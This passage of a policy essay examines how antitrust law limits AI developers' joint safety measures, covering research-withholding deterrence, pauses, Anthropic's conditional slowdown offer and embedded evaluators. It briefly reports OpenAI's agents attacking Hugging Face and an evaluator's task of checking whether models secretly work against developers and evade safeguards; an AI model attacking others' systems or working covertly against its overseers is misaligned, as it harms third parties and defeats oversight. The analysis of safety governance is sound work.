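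It is therefore legally safer for companies to act alone, though this puts less pressure on the violator. Suppose four companies each give a fifth research that is worth 1 a year to it, and the fifth company's discount factor δ is 0.9. With perfect evidence, one company that withholds its research for the following year can deter a violation worth up to 0.9. All four could deter one worth up to 3.6, but an agreement between them to withhold research risks being an illegal boycott.

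Felstead points out a similar problem with pauses. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that the companies had an agreement. A single company can safely publish what it demands from a rival and when it will resume cooperation, but if several companies published the same terms together, the document could become evidence against them.

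Even public support for a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Six days later four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, claiming that they had made an illegal deal that would give customers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object only to an agreed slowdown, not to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to show that public replies to an essay amounted to an agreement, but their case illustrates why a company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

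### The reply that the law already allows safety cooperation

Many antitrust officials think the companies exaggerate the legal risk of cooperating on safety. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk, if they did it properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that warnings about malicious users or weaknesses in AI models resemble this kind of sharing. It also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, who said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

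OpenAI's conduct gives this view some support. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the companies needed no waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

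The two positions may concern different kinds of discussion. The 2014 statement covers threat information, but not agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Because it is about sharing, it also gives little assurance to companies that agree to stop sharing with a particular rival.

Some officials and competitors suspect the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. This worry is stronger for suspension, because leading developers that could lawfully cut off violators could also accuse a newcomer of violations in order to exclude it.

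Guidance from the authorities could settle some of this without an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department and the FTC are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). But guidance doesn't bind customers or state governments, who can still sue.

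In the fourth of Alaga and Schuett's versions, the law would require developers to pause at a stated danger level. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Alaga and Schuett's version with a shared auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, but it remains risky because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

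### Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would pause too.

In a 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic said it would expect to slow its work, or halt it for a time, provided that the other leading companies did the same and outsiders could verify it. It argued that a unilateral pause would only change which company was in front.

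Anthropic's offer resembles reciprocal suspension because its response depends on what other developers do. But if they refused, Anthropic would withhold only its own restraint, so a company that wanted to race lost nothing by ignoring the offer. The word "expect" also leaves Anthropic room to back out. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Until developers agree on those rules, nobody can tell whether they have met Anthropic's condition.

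Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards a slower pace. Each company would first admit independent evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass particular safety checks before work on it continued. The last step would extend coordination to other countries, including non-democratic ones. The first step requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else.

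OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, not in return for a rival's restraint. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop work for its own reasons, but it is not evidence that a conditional offer can make one stop.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When Alaga and Schuett wrote in 2023, outside testers typically got early access to a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company and can watch training, follow decisions and question staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge on the day Amodei made it. Both companies then joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes outside evaluation.

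On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others in the field set out what would make such evaluators credible, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). These conditions include that evaluators control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company. The same day, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator with such large business ties may hesitate to embarrass its partner.

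Anthropic's next arrangement was stronger. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

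OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations.

| Evaluator | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
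| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

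The pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. A company could behave well for that long and relax its standards afterwards.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's rules for publishing what employees say. Apollo must establish the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then learn that something was missing, which is weaker than evidence of a violation but could justify asking for more access.

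METR now has a role at both companies, which makes it a little like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version. It would need to see more of a company's training to confirm a pause, because its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, and a company could stop that run and continue another.

### What better detection could achieve

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much evaluators might add to deterrence. Suppose a developer would permanently lose joint research worth $100 million a year if anyone noticed that it had skipped its safety tests. Its discount factor δ is 0.9, and there are no false alarms. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each year, the threat deters violations worth up to $31 million a year. If evaluators raise that chance to 20 percent, the limit rises to $64 million a year.

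If skipping the tests were worth $1 billion a year to the company because it could release its models earlier, the threat would fail in both cases, since even perfect detection would raise the limit only to $90 million. Evaluators could still matter because customers, courts and governments can act on what they publish, and might impose penalties much larger than any benefit a rival could withhold.

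Developers choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangements, which are voluntary. But an evaluator that loses access can say so publicly. A developer that shares research with another could therefore make sharing conditional on the other's evaluators keeping their access, just as a government can make its cooperation with another government conditional on inspectors keeping their access to prison camps.
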